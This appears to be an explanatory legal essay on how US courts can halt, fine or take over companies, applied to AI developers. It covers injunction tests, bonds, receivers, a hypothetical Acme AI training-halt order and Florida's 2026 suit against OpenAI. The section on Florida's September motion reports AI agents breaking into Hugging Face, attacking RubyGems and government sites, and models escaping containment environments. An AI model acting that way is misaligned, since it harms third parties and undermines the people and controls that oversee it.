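# How courts can halt, punish or take over a company, and how fast they could reach an AI developer

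## What a court can do to a company, and who can ask it to

A US court can order a company to stop an activity. If the company disobeys, the court can fine it or jail its officers, and in some cases it can transfer control of the business from its managers to an outsider. Judges developed these powers for investment frauds, unpaid debts and quarrels among owners, but they also apply to a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI).

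### Plaintiff, claim and jurisdiction

A judge who learns that a company is doing something dangerous can do nothing about it until somebody sues. Even then, courts usually issue orders on a party's motion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025), although a judge may also act without one.

The plaintiff needs a legal claim, meaning that the defendant has broken or is about to break a rule that gives this plaintiff a right to sue. In federal court a private plaintiff also needs standing, which requires a concrete injury of its own, actual or imminent, that the court could remedy. Someone who fears that an AI system may one day harm everybody will usually fail that test. Federal agencies and state attorneys general draw their authority to sue largely from statutes, so they are the most likely plaintiffs in a case about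 danger to the public.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sues over securities fraud, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sues over "unfair or deceptive" business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo on what the US government could do about advanced AI without new legislation, explains how section 5 might apply to a developer. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can sue before anyone is harmed. It can also pursue a company whose product criminals foreseeably misuse, and it has won several settlements that required companies to delete models developed using illegally collected data. These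 powers would help against an AI developer only if courts accepted that releasing a model without good safety practice is itself unfair or deceptive. The memo also cites commentators who consider section 5 an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development.

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer laws and can add claims under the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, does both. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). Florida seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, the surrender of profits, and an order governing the company's conduct.

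Private plaintiffs tend to want something narrower. Shareholders sue directors for breaching their duties, often on the company's behalf. Creditors sue for what the company owes them, and a group that meets certain requirements can force it into bankruptcy by filing an involuntary petition (U.S. Courts, *Chapter 11*). Rivals sue over antitrust violations, stolen trade secrets or infringed patents and copyrights, and they often ask for an order to stop because their losses are hard to measure in money. Injured users and their families sue for negligence or for a defective product. One such lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the mass shooting at Florida State University (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). These plaintiffs mostly seek damages, and a company that pays damages may go on as before.

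The court must also have jurisdiction, or legal authority, over both the type of dispute and the defendant. Federal courts hear claims under federal law and many disputes between citizens of different states. State courts hear most other cases, and Florida chose one of its own, the circuit court in Highlands County. A company must answer almost any claim in the state that chartered it and in the state where it has its headquarters. In other states, it must answer claims that arise from its business there. The large American developers can therefore hardly avoid US courts altogether, though they can argue about which court should hear a case. A foreign developer with no American operations might avoid them, and a judge who asserted authority over it would probably need a foreign court's help to enforce an order.

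### The powers, from mildest to most severe

The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 1 Limitation on Enforcement of Contempt Orders* (2025) defines an injunction as a judge's command to do or refrain from doing a particular thing. It can be directed at a company as well as a person. A temporary restraining order (TRO) is an emergency injunction that lasts days or weeks, and a judge may issue it before hearing the other side. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the other side and lasts until the court decides the case. Some states, including Florida, call it a temporary injunction. A permanent injunction comes at the end of the case, if the plaintiff wins.

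A person or company that disobeys a court order can be fined or jailed for contempt of court. Civil contempt is meant to make the defendant obey or to compensate the other side for the disobedience. To force compliance, the judge may set a fine that grows daily, or jail an officer, until the defendant complies. Criminal contempt punishes disobedience that has already happened, so later compliance does not erase it, and the accused generally gets the protections of a criminal trial. The civil penalties in Florida's complaint differ from both kinds of contempt because they would punish the company for breaking a statute, whether or not it ever disobeyed a judge.

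The most drastic power is to replace the people in charge, which US law allows in several ways. A court can appoint a receiver to hold and manage property or a whole company. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on receivers explains that the agency typically recommends one when it fears that a defendant will waste or hide assets. It adds that the judge's order sets the receiver's powers and that the receiver answers to the judge, not the SEC. The National Law Review notes that other regulators, creditors and feuding shareholders use receivers too. Delaware corporate law also provides for custodians, who are similar but usually keep the company going rather than liquidate it. Both roles exist to preserve value while people fight over it. A rich AI developer that isn't hiding money fits that pattern poorly, even if its conduct is dangerous.

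Bankruptcy can also take control of a company away from its managers. In a chapter 11 case, the American procedure for reorganizing a company that cannot pay its debts, the existing managers normally stay and run the business under court supervision as the "debtor in possession." But creditors, other interested parties or the U.S. trustee (a Justice Department official who monitors bankruptcies) can ask the judge to appoint a chapter 11 trustee, an outsider who takes over management. The judge must do so if there is cause, which includes fraud, dishonesty, incompetence and gross mismanagement, or if the change serves creditors and owners. U.S. Courts says such appointments are rare. Managers can also agree to step aside, as the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did when he signed control over to an outside chief executive in November 2022.

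Injunctions and contempt sanctions leave a company's managers in charge and press them to obey. A manager who is willing to pay the fine or sit in jail can still refuse, and the forbidden activity continues in the meantime. Appointing a receiver or trustee transfers legal authority to someone else, who can then sign contracts, draw on the bank accounts and dismiss staff without the old managers' consent. In practice, the receiver or trustee may still need their cooperation if only they know the passwords.

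Federal courts also have a tool that falls between the two. Under Rule 70 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (reprinted in Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026, *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*), if a party fails to perform a specific act required by a judgment, the court may appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense. The act then counts as if the party had done it. For land or goods within the district, the court can instead transfer title by judgment. Appointing someone else works well for signing a deed, but less well for an act that takes knowledge or access only the company's own engineers have. The rule also applies only after a judgment, which usually comes late in a case.

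### Whom an order binds

Because a company acts through people, Rule 65(d)(2) extends an injunction against it to its officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and to anyone else "in active concert or participation" with the company or with them. The order binds these people only if they have actual notice of it. Notice does not require formal delivery, so an engineer who learns of the order from a colleague's email has notice. Under Rule 71, a court enforces the order against any of these people by the same procedure it would use against a party.

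It is harder to tell whether an injunction binds outsiders who merely do business with the defendant. In *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1*, the plaintiffs asked for an injunction that named service providers as bound by it, and the judge struck that language. The judge reasoned that it was unnecessary if the providers were in active concert with the defendants, because the rule already bound them, and that otherwise it would bind people who had never had a chance to be heard. The judge did not decide whether the providers were in active concert. The same problem arises when an AI developer rents its computers from a cloud company. An injunction against the developer probably binds a cloud company that knowingly helps break it, but a plaintiff who wants certainty would do better to sue the cloud company as well, which would require a claim against it.

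Receivership orders often reach further because they are directed at property. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. StraightPath Venture Partners LLC et al* (2022), the court took "exclusive jurisdiction and possession" of the defendant entities' assets, wherever they were. The order listed accounts at financial firms and transfer agents (the firms that keep a company's register of shareholders) and addressed everyone with direct or indirect control over the assets.

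### Who carries orders out

Judges have almost no force of their own, so federal judges rely on the U.S. Marshals Service for arrests and seizures. The United States Code's *Powers and duties* (2020) section requires the marshals to "obey, execute, and enforce all orders" of the federal courts, but they are part of the executive branch. Congress created them in 1789, and they have worked under the Attorney General since 1861, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Court Officers and Staff*. Judges also depend on federal prosecutors, who normally bring criminal contempt cases at a judge's request, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The president can pardon criminal contempt but cannot lift civil contempt sanctions.

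Courts have some ways to act when the executive branch will not help. If prosecutors decline a contempt case, the judge must appoint another lawyer to bring it. The Supreme Court recognized that power of appointment in *Young v. United States ex rel. Vuitton*, and an article on the legal site Just Security argues from the decision that judges must also be able to find substitutes for marshals who refuse to act. The law professor Noll (2025) agrees in *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive*. He considers the authority to appoint deputies well established, though he grants that courts have rarely used it. Both pieces are about government officials who defy a court. Marshals would normally have no reason to hold back against a private company, and the government might well be the plaintiff. The courts' reliance on the executive would start to matter if the White House took the company's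 side.

Private firms do much of the work of enforcing court orders. A bank blocks an account, or a domain registrar, which records who controls a web address, reassigns the address. These firms usually comply because they have little to gain by risking contempt of court for a customer, while the executives of the company targeted by the order may have a great deal to gain.

### Court orders and executive directives

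The government can sometimes act against a company without going to court. An agency or the president can issue an executive directive, a command under a statute that can take effect at once. On August 26, 2022, the Commerce Department sent the chipmaker Nvidia an "is informed" letter requiring a license to export certain chips to China and Russia. The Institute for Law & AI notes that such letters let the department act immediately, without slow public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the power to send these letters as the most likely basis for the unpublished June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to disable two of its Claude models.

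A company subject to a directive has to bring the lawsuit itself, and it suffers from any delay. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, began in February 2026 over the company's fear that the military would use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. According to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, one of them gives a company 60 days to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic (2026) stated in its brief there that it received notice on March 4. It sought review on March 9.

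On March 26 a federal judge in California suspended the other designation, along with a presidential directive telling all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). On April 8 the Washington court declined to pause the designation before it, even though it thought the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm in the meantime (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). In August the California court ruled that the designation it had suspended was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On September 25 the Washington court upheld the designation before it by two votes to one, after that designation had been in force for more than six months (Huamani,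 *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

Anthropic obeyed the June directive and fought the Pentagon in court. If a company openly defied a directive, the executive branch would usually end up in court too, because an agency ordinarily has to go before a judge to jail an executive or install a new manager.

### The question of speed

Courts can act quickly, but what happens after an order is less predictable, as a 2025 dispute over foreign aid described by the Congressional Research Service shows. On February 13, a judge in Washington issued a temporary restraining order that barred the State Department from suspending certain payments. The judge had to issue two further orders to enforce it, the second with a deadline of midnight on February 26. Shortly before the deadline, the Chief Justice put that second order on hold. The Supreme Court let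 it stand a week later, after the deadline had passed, and on March 10 the judge issued a preliminary injunction that again required payment. A company might have complied sooner, because judges hesitate to fine a government department.

With most companies, a delay of some weeks causes financial losses that a court can later compensate. But an AI developer can use those weeks to finish training a model or to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone with enough computers can run. The developer that matters most here is one whose management contests or ignores orders instead of complying while it appeals. How long would it take after somebody files suit for such a company to stop, or for somebody else to be running it?

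## How a court orders a company to stop

A lawsuit to stop a company from doing something begins with a complaint, which sets out the facts, the legal claims and what the plaintiff wants from the court. Filing it doesn't stop the company, and trial may be a year or more away, so a plaintiff who needs faster action also files a motion asking for an order in the meantime. No witness has testified at that point, so the plaintiff attaches sworn evidence, usually declarations (written statements signed under penalty of perjury). A former engineer might describe what an AI developer is training, and an outside expert might explain why it is dangerous.

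If serious harm could occur before a hearing, the judge may issue a temporary restraining order (TRO). At the hearing, both sides argue and sometimes call witnesses, and the judge then grants or denies a preliminary injunction. A plaintiff who wins at trial can get a permanent injunction. A federal judge can speed up the process by holding the trial early and combining it with the preliminary injunction hearing. Many cases settle before trial, so the preliminary injunction ruling often matters most.

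### Emergency orders

Rule 65(b), reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, lets a federal judge issue a temporary restraining order without notice to the defendant if the plaintiff meets two requirements. Specific facts in a sworn document must clearly show that the plaintiff will suffer immediate and irreparable injury before the defendant can respond. The plaintiff's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts to give notice and why the court should not require it. Judges typically skip notice when a warning would itself cause the harm, for example by prompting the defendant to empty a bank account. An AI developer that heard of the motion might copy its model weights to a server abroad the same day, but the plaintiff would need evidence that this particular company was likely to do that.

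A judge can issue a temporary restraining order (TRO) within hours because the process takes few steps. The judge reads the motion and the declarations, perhaps telephones the lawyers, and signs a draft order that the plaintiff has provided. Many courts keep a judge on call for nights and weekends.

A temporary restraining order issued without notice lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it by the same period for good cause, but any longer extension requires the defendant's consent. The judge must hold the preliminary injunction hearing at the earliest possible time, ahead of nearly everything else on the calendar. The defendant can ask the judge to lift the order after giving the plaintiff two days' notice, or less if the judge allows it.

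### The four-part test

The standard for a preliminary injunction in federal court comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups sought to protect whales by restricting the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California. The Court held that a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win its case and to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Federal judges generally apply the same test to a temporary restraining order (TRO). State courts, including the one in Florida where the state's attorney general has sought an injunction against OpenAI, use their own versions.

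To show that it is likely to succeed, a plaintiff that wants to halt a training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model) needs a rule that the training itself breaks. Most of the available claims are poorly suited to this. Consumer protection law, for example, deals mainly with what a company sells and tells its customers. The remedy also has to match the claim. In *Winter*, the groups claimed that the Navy had to write an environmental impact statement, and the Court observed that even a final victory on that claim would not justify stopping the sonar. By the same logic, a developer that had misled the public about its safety testing could expect an order to stop misleading the public, but might be able to continue training.

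The legal claim that comes closest to stopping a training run may have nothing to do with AI. On May 6, 2026, the civil rights organization NAACP asked a federal court in Mississippi to shut down the gas turbines that power a data center of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now belongs to SpaceX. In the brief, Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group, argued that the company had built the plant without any air pollution permits. The Clean Air Act plainly requires permits for many power plants and lets private groups sue, so the plaintiffs did not need to argue that AI models are dangerous. Shutting off the power would delay training only until the company found electricity or computers elsewhere.

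Irreparable harm is harm that money cannot make good afterwards. The lower courts in *Winter* had required only a "possibility" of it, which the Supreme Court called too lenient. The plaintiff must show that the harm is likely to occur before the court can decide the case. That is a serious obstacle for anyone who fears a catastrophe whose probability and date are uncertain. Most of the harm a model could do would also come after training, when somebody uses it or steals it, so a plaintiff who wants to stop training would have to explain why the judge should not wait until release. The plaintiff might show that the developer uses unfinished models internally, or that its security is too weak to prevent a theft, since nobody can recall stolen weights.

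In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers failed at roughly this point when they tried to bar Anthropic from training future models on their song lyrics. According to *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, an article by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, Judge Eumi K. Lee found that the damage to reputation they described came mostly from what the model wrote and not from its training. She also thought money could probably compensate them for any lost license fees.

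One remark in *Winter* might help a plaintiff. The Court found it relevant that the Navy had used sonar in those waters for 40 years and was not starting a "new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment." Training the most capable model yet built looks more like that kind of new activity. But the remark concerned a statute that requires federal agencies, not private companies, to study the effects of their actions beforehand, so a judge could reasonably give the remark little weight.

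On the balance of hardships, the developer would argue that a halt would idle its chips, worry its investors and let rivals pull ahead. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, made a similar argument when Amazon sued to keep the shopping agents in Perplexity's Comet browser out of customers' Amazon accounts. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity’s Comet browser from Amazon’s accounts* (2026) reports that the company warned of losing its "first-mover advantage." Judge Maxine Chesney rejected the argument, partly because Comet could still visit the rest of the web and partly because courts give little protection to profits from illegal conduct. A plaintiff can make a training halt seem less harsh by letting the developer save its progress. Engineers routinely save copies of a half-trained model, called checkpoints, and can resume training from them later, so a pause would cost rent and delay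 the work but need not destroy it.

A judge's view of the public interest may depend on what the government says. In *Winter* the Court deferred to senior officers who swore that realistic sonar training was vital, and did not consider the question close. In the xAI case, the Justice Department asked on June 15 to intervene and to have the suit dismissed, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams (2026). It told the court that the suit threatened "American national, economic, and energy security," as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* reports. The court refused to dismiss the suit and confirmed that the NAACP could sue, according to Ireland (2026) in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, but the plaintiffs needed about four and a half months to get past that objection. A developer whose models the military uses could probably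 find an official to sign a declaration like the Navy's, unless the government was suing.

### When a statute authorizes the injunction

Congress often expressly authorizes agencies to seek injunctions, and some courts used to think this also made the injunctions easier to get. When the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) asked a court to make Starbucks rehire seven workers in Memphis who had been trying to unionize, the judge used a two-part test. The first part required only "reasonable cause" to believe that Starbucks had broken the law, which meant a legal theory that was "substantial and not frivolous." The second required that an injunction be "just and proper." The judge granted most of what the Board requested.

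In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) the Supreme Court rejected that test. The Court held that the labor statute did not displace the ordinary rules, so the Board had to satisfy all four parts of *Winter*. Judges did not have to defer to the position on the facts and law that the Board adopted for the lawsuit. Justice Jackson agreed that *Winter* applied but would have kept some deference. She pointed out that the Board had screened almost 20,000 charges in 2023 and authorized only 14 requests for injunctions.

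The ruling may change less than it seems to. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney ex rel. NLRB* (2024), cites research that judges denied nearly half of the NLRB's requests in regions with the looser test, compared with about 30 percent where they already used the stricter *Winter* test. It also argues that courts can still defer to an agency's administrative law judge, a relatively neutral official who hears evidence, if that judge has already ruled. An AI regulator could use the same route, but it is slow. At the NLRB, going from complaint to decision or settlement took an average of 286 days in 2021.

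Congress can still relax the test if it does so clearly. The FTC's statute requires judges to weigh the equities and the agency's likelihood of ultimate success, and does not mention irreparable harm. Defendants have argued since *Starbucks* that the FTC must prove such harm anyway, but the agency has a decent answer in the statute's wording. A statute that banned certain training runs and required courts to halt violations without proof of irreparable harm would remove the hardest part of the test for an AI case, though the agency would still have to prove the violation.

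### The bond

If a judge grants an injunction before trial and it turns out to be wrong, the company will have lost money by obeying it. Rule 65(c) therefore requires the plaintiff to post security, usually a bond, in an amount the judge considers proper to cover that loss. Courts generally don't let the company recover more than the bond, so both sides argue over its size.

The bond for an order against a large AI developer could be enormous. Perplexity asked for a $1 billion bond, based on the value of the whole company. Judge Chesney required none, because the order affected only one use of one product and Perplexity had not shown what that use was worth. A judge would find it harder to require no bond for a halt to a developer's main training run. The developer's lawyers could put a daily price on the idle computers, and few private plaintiffs could cover it. Judges can set a token bond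 or none in cases brought for the public benefit, as the NAACP asked in Mississippi.

The rule exempts the United States, its officers and its agencies. It does not mention states, so a state attorney general in federal court would have to ask the judge for leniency.

### A vague order and a precise one

Under Rule 65(d)(1), an injunction must give the judge's reasons, state its terms specifically, and describe in reasonable detail what the company must do or stop doing. It can't refer to the complaint or another document for that description. The requirement protects people who could go to jail for misinterpreting the order. It also helps the plaintiff, because a judge will rarely punish someone for breaking an unclear command.

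The music publishers also could not tell Judge Lee how many songs their proposed injunction would cover, or how Anthropic was supposed to find out. She called its scope "elusive and poorly defined," according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers’ Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025). The publishers first filed their motion in November 2023 and lost it in March 2025, after the case moved to another court, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee denies Concord Music’s motion for preliminary injunction on Anthropic’s training* (2025).

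Now take an imaginary developer, Acme AI, which is training a model called Model 7. A worried plaintiff might propose this:

> Acme must stop unsafe AI development.

Acme's managers could read that, declare in good faith that their work is safe, and carry on. To punish them the judge would first have to decide what "unsafe" means, which is the question the whole lawsuit is about. A usable preliminary injunction would look more like this:

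> 1. Acme must pause training Model 7 by 6 p.m. on March 3. It may first save a checkpoint. It must not resume training from any copy of Model 7, under any name.
> 2. Acme must not start any other training run that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, whether on its Ohio cluster, its Texas cluster or any other computers it owns, rents or borrows.
> 3. Acme may keep running Models 5 and 6 for customers, and may run Model 7 to test its safety. It must not train any model on the results of those tests.
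> 4. Acme must log every job on these computers, including its start and end times, the chips it uses and the model files it reads or writes. Acme must not alter or delete the logs.
> 5. The monitor, Jane Doe, may read the logs, enter both sites and question staff. She will report to the court every week.
> 6. By March 5, an officer of Acme must file a sworn statement describing how the company has complied.
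>
> This order lasts until the court decides the case or changes the order.

The judge would also give reasons and define terms such as "training run." The court could then tell mostly from computer records whether Acme obeyed. If the log shows thousands of chips in Ohio updating Model 7 on March 10, Acme has broken the order, even if its managers believe the work is safe.

Each paragraph also closes a loophole in the one before it. Without the words "under any name," Acme could rename the run and continue it. If the order named only the two clusters, Acme could rent a third. Letting Acme run finished models, which engineers call inference, keeps the order from shutting down a business that nobody has shown to be unlawful. In *Winter*, an appeals court had rejected the first judge's blanket ban on sonar in the exercises as too broad and sent the case back for narrower restrictions. But inference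 can also produce training data, because developers often have a model attempt tasks and then train it on the graded attempts, so paragraph 3 limits what Acme may do with its test results.

Judge Chesney's order against Perplexity shows that courts will write this way about AI. She defined "AI agents," barred them from Amazon's password-protected accounts, ordered the company to destroy the customer data it had obtained, and required a sworn declaration of compliance. The order came about four months after Amazon sued, and she delayed its effect for a week so that Perplexity could ask an appeals court to block it. Amazon could watch its own servers for violations, but an outsider cannot easily see what a developer is training, so the Acme order needs logs and a monitor.

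Because the order is so precise, Acme could train many models just below the threshold, or improve Model 6 by building better software around it, without violating the order. The plaintiff would then have to ask the judge to amend it.

### Deciding a technical question quickly

Most judges have never seen a training cluster, and a judge with two days to decide will rely heavily on declarations. Useful declarations explain in ordinary words what the company is doing, what could go wrong before trial and how a pause would work. A filing without that explanation is easy for the defendant to oppose. When a plaintiff in Virginia sought an emergency order in 2025 against OpenAI and eight other defendants, she accused them of things like "reverse hash-resonance mapping." OpenAI (2025) replied in its opposition, "It is not clear what those words mean." It added that she had waived oral argument,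 which undercut her claim of an emergency, and that the court in Virginia had no jurisdiction over it.

The plaintiff also needs facts that only the developer has, such as the names of its training runs and where they take place. An insider may supply them. Otherwise, the plaintiff can ask for expedited discovery, an early order requiring the developer to hand over documents or answer questions under oath. The plaintiff can then use this information to write a more precise injunction. A cautious judge might start with a TRO that requires the developer to preserve its logs and provide a sworn list of its current large runs.

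The company will object that such details are trade secrets, and some of them would help a thief. Judges respond by sealing documents and letting only outside lawyers and approved experts see them. They can also seal part of an injunction, but the engineers who have to obey it must be able to read the terms.

A judge who needs continuing help can appoint a special master, often a lawyer or technical expert, to work through disputed details and report back. Acme's monitor could hold that position. Under Rule 53 the judge must first give the parties notice and a chance to object, so a master is of little use on the first night. The judge's power to delegate is also limited. In 1998 a federal appeals court threw out the appointment of a law professor as special master in a case about Microsoft's software because he was supposed to resolve the central dispute himself. A judge could ask a master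 whether a log shows training or inference, but would still have to decide whether the training is unlawful.

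## Lawsuits that asked courts to restrain or restructure OpenAI

Florida has asked a state court for an injunction against developing new AI models, which is close to the imaginary Acme order. By early December 2026, nobody had reported a ruling on that request. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, asked a federal court to remove two of OpenAI's leaders and undo its corporate restructuring, and he lost. Other plaintiffs have asked for much less, and at least one of them got what they asked for.

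### Florida's complaint and the fight over which court

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. The complaint mainly concerns ChatGPT as the public uses it. Florida accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users of the chatbot's dangers and of releasing it in the state without proper safeguards (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Uthmeier asked the court to stop these practices "in the State of Florida." The state sued Altman personally on the theory that he chose which features went into the product.

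*OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI had removed the case to federal court. A defendant can remove a case that the plaintiff could have filed in federal court, and the state court must stop work on it while it is there. Out-of-state companies usually remove cases on the ground that the parties are citizens of different states, but OpenAI could not do so because a state is not a citizen of any state. It therefore needed the case to raise a federal question. Florida had accused OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 in violation of a federal privacy law, but its complaint also said that it was bringing no federal claims and cited federal statutes only as standards of fair conduct.

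Florida called OpenAI's arguments for federal court "frivolous" and an attempt at delay (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). The federal judge agreed that the case belonged in state court. According to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, September 10, 2026), the judge found that a state consumer claim does not become federal just because it relies on the violation of a federal law, and that "complete preemption" did not apply. Under that doctrine, a few federal statutes displace state law so thoroughly that any claim in their field counts as federal. The dispute over which court should hear the case had taken up most of the summer, and no court had yet considered whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

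Florida could have asked the federal court for an injunction while it waited. Uthmeier requested one in 2025 in a case against Snapchat, but a federal court denied both the injunction and his request to return the case to state court (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*, 2025).

### The September motion

On September 28, back in Highlands County, Uthmeier moved for a temporary injunction. Rohrer (2026), in *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development*, and Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, describe the order he wanted. It would stop OpenAI from:

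- developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails;
- letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT, or collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
- giving ChatGPT human attributes, including the use of first-person language;
- having ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged;
- advertising ChatGPT as "safe, accurate, or reliable."

The order would bind Altman too, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

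The first demand goes well beyond the complaint's focus on ChatGPT users, and Uthmeier supported it with events that mostly happened after June. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attacked the coding service RubyGems. They had gained access to an Australian health department site and tried to hack US government websites. The motion cited an Axios report that OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models misbehaved, for example by escaping the closed environments built to contain them. Walker and Lotz note that most of the incidents investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm.

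Uthmeier also quoted people who know the technology, including Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, who had written that month of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." Christiano added that he did not think OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Such statements from a defendant's own leadership help a plaintiff more than a hired expert's testimony. Florida even argued that OpenAI had in effect agreed to the injunction, telling the court, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

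That overstates what OpenAI had agreed to, because a company can want rules for its whole industry and still object to an order that stops it alone. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Axios that the company wanted policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company." Pusateri also said that OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models the previous Friday and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (2026). On the day of the motion, OpenAI also said it was scrapping the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

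A judge may see little urgency in forbidding something the company has already stopped. But courts distrust a halt that the defendant can end at will, and while the pause lasted, OpenAI could hardly argue that an order to pause would ruin the company.

Nobody had reported a hearing or ruling on the motion by early December 2026, almost ten weeks after Florida filed it. Florida had asked for a temporary injunction rather than an emergency order, so the judge was under less pressure to act within days.

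### Whether a Florida judge could halt training

Florida has some advantages in its own courts that it would lack in federal court. Florida judges often presume irreparable harm when a government body sues to enforce the law, which would spare the state from having to prove the hardest part of the injunction test. Florida's procedural rules also let the judge waive the bond when the state is the plaintiff.

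The circuit court in Highlands County is part of the state court system, and its orders can apply to conduct outside the county and even outside the state. An injunction binds the defendant wherever it acts, so a court with jurisdiction over OpenAI can forbid it to do something in Texas.

It is harder to show that the court has jurisdiction over this particular claim. The OpenAI companies are all chartered in Delaware with headquarters in San Francisco, so Florida relies on ChatGPT's millions of users in the state and the revenue they bring in. Those ties are a sound basis for claims about what ChatGPT did to Floridians, but a weaker one for claims about an unfinished model that OpenAI is training elsewhere and that nobody in Florida has used.

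The US Constitution also limits how far one state can govern conduct in another. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court said a state may not impose economic penalties on a company to change conduct that is lawful in other states. Yet in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all of those pigs. By analogy, Florida could more easily defend an order that barred OpenAI from *offering in Florida* any model trained without outside safety testing. OpenAI could then cut off its Florida users and train as before, but it would lose the market in the country's third most populous state.

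Courts in California or Texas would not have to enforce a temporary injunction from a Florida court, because it is not a final judgment. Florida would have to rely mainly on pressure it could apply within the state.

Even if the court has authority over OpenAI's training, the state's legal claims may not cover it. Florida's consumer protection statute applies to "trade or commerce," which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing goods or services. Training an unreleased model is hard to fit into that list. The state could reply that OpenAI trains models to sell them, but that reasoning would bring almost everything a company does in its laboratories under consumer law.

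Florida's claims about data may give a court a stronger basis for restricting development. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's default setting lets OpenAI use conversations to improve the product, so OpenAI develops it with private information from Floridians, including children. If Florida proves that this is unlawful, a judge could reasonably forbid OpenAI to train on that information, but a ban on all new models would go much further than the violation.

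Public nuisance, an old claim against activities that unreasonably interfere with the public's health or safety, is more flexible. It does not require a sale, and a court can sometimes stop a nuisance before it does damage if the danger is clear enough. The agent incidents support this claim because they suggest that a developer's AI can hurt people who never bought anything from the developer. But Florida would have to connect the danger to the public in Florida, and the best-known targets in its motion were an Australian portal, federal websites and private technology companies.

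Florida's own case law is not encouraging for the state either. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), a state appeals court threw out a suit by Miami-Dade County asking judges to make gun manufacturers redesign their products. The court thought the county was trying to use the judiciary to regulate firearms, which was the legislature's job. OpenAI would surely argue that regulating AI is the legislature's job too. Florida could answer that gun manufacturers lose control of their guns once they sell them, while ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls.

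The phrase "independent safety guardrails" is the easiest part of the request to attack and also the easiest to repair. It could mean an outside laboratory that tests each model, an auditor who can veto a training run, or a technical device that shuts a model down. It is also unclear who counts as independent if OpenAI pays them, and whether "new model" includes an improved version of an old one. Florida's rules require the same detail as the federal ones, and an engineer who wanted to obey this order would not know what to do. The judge could fix that by naming the evaluator, listing the tests, setting a size above which a training run counts as a new model, and saying who decides whether the model has passed. All of that would require expert evidence, and OpenAI would contest every item.

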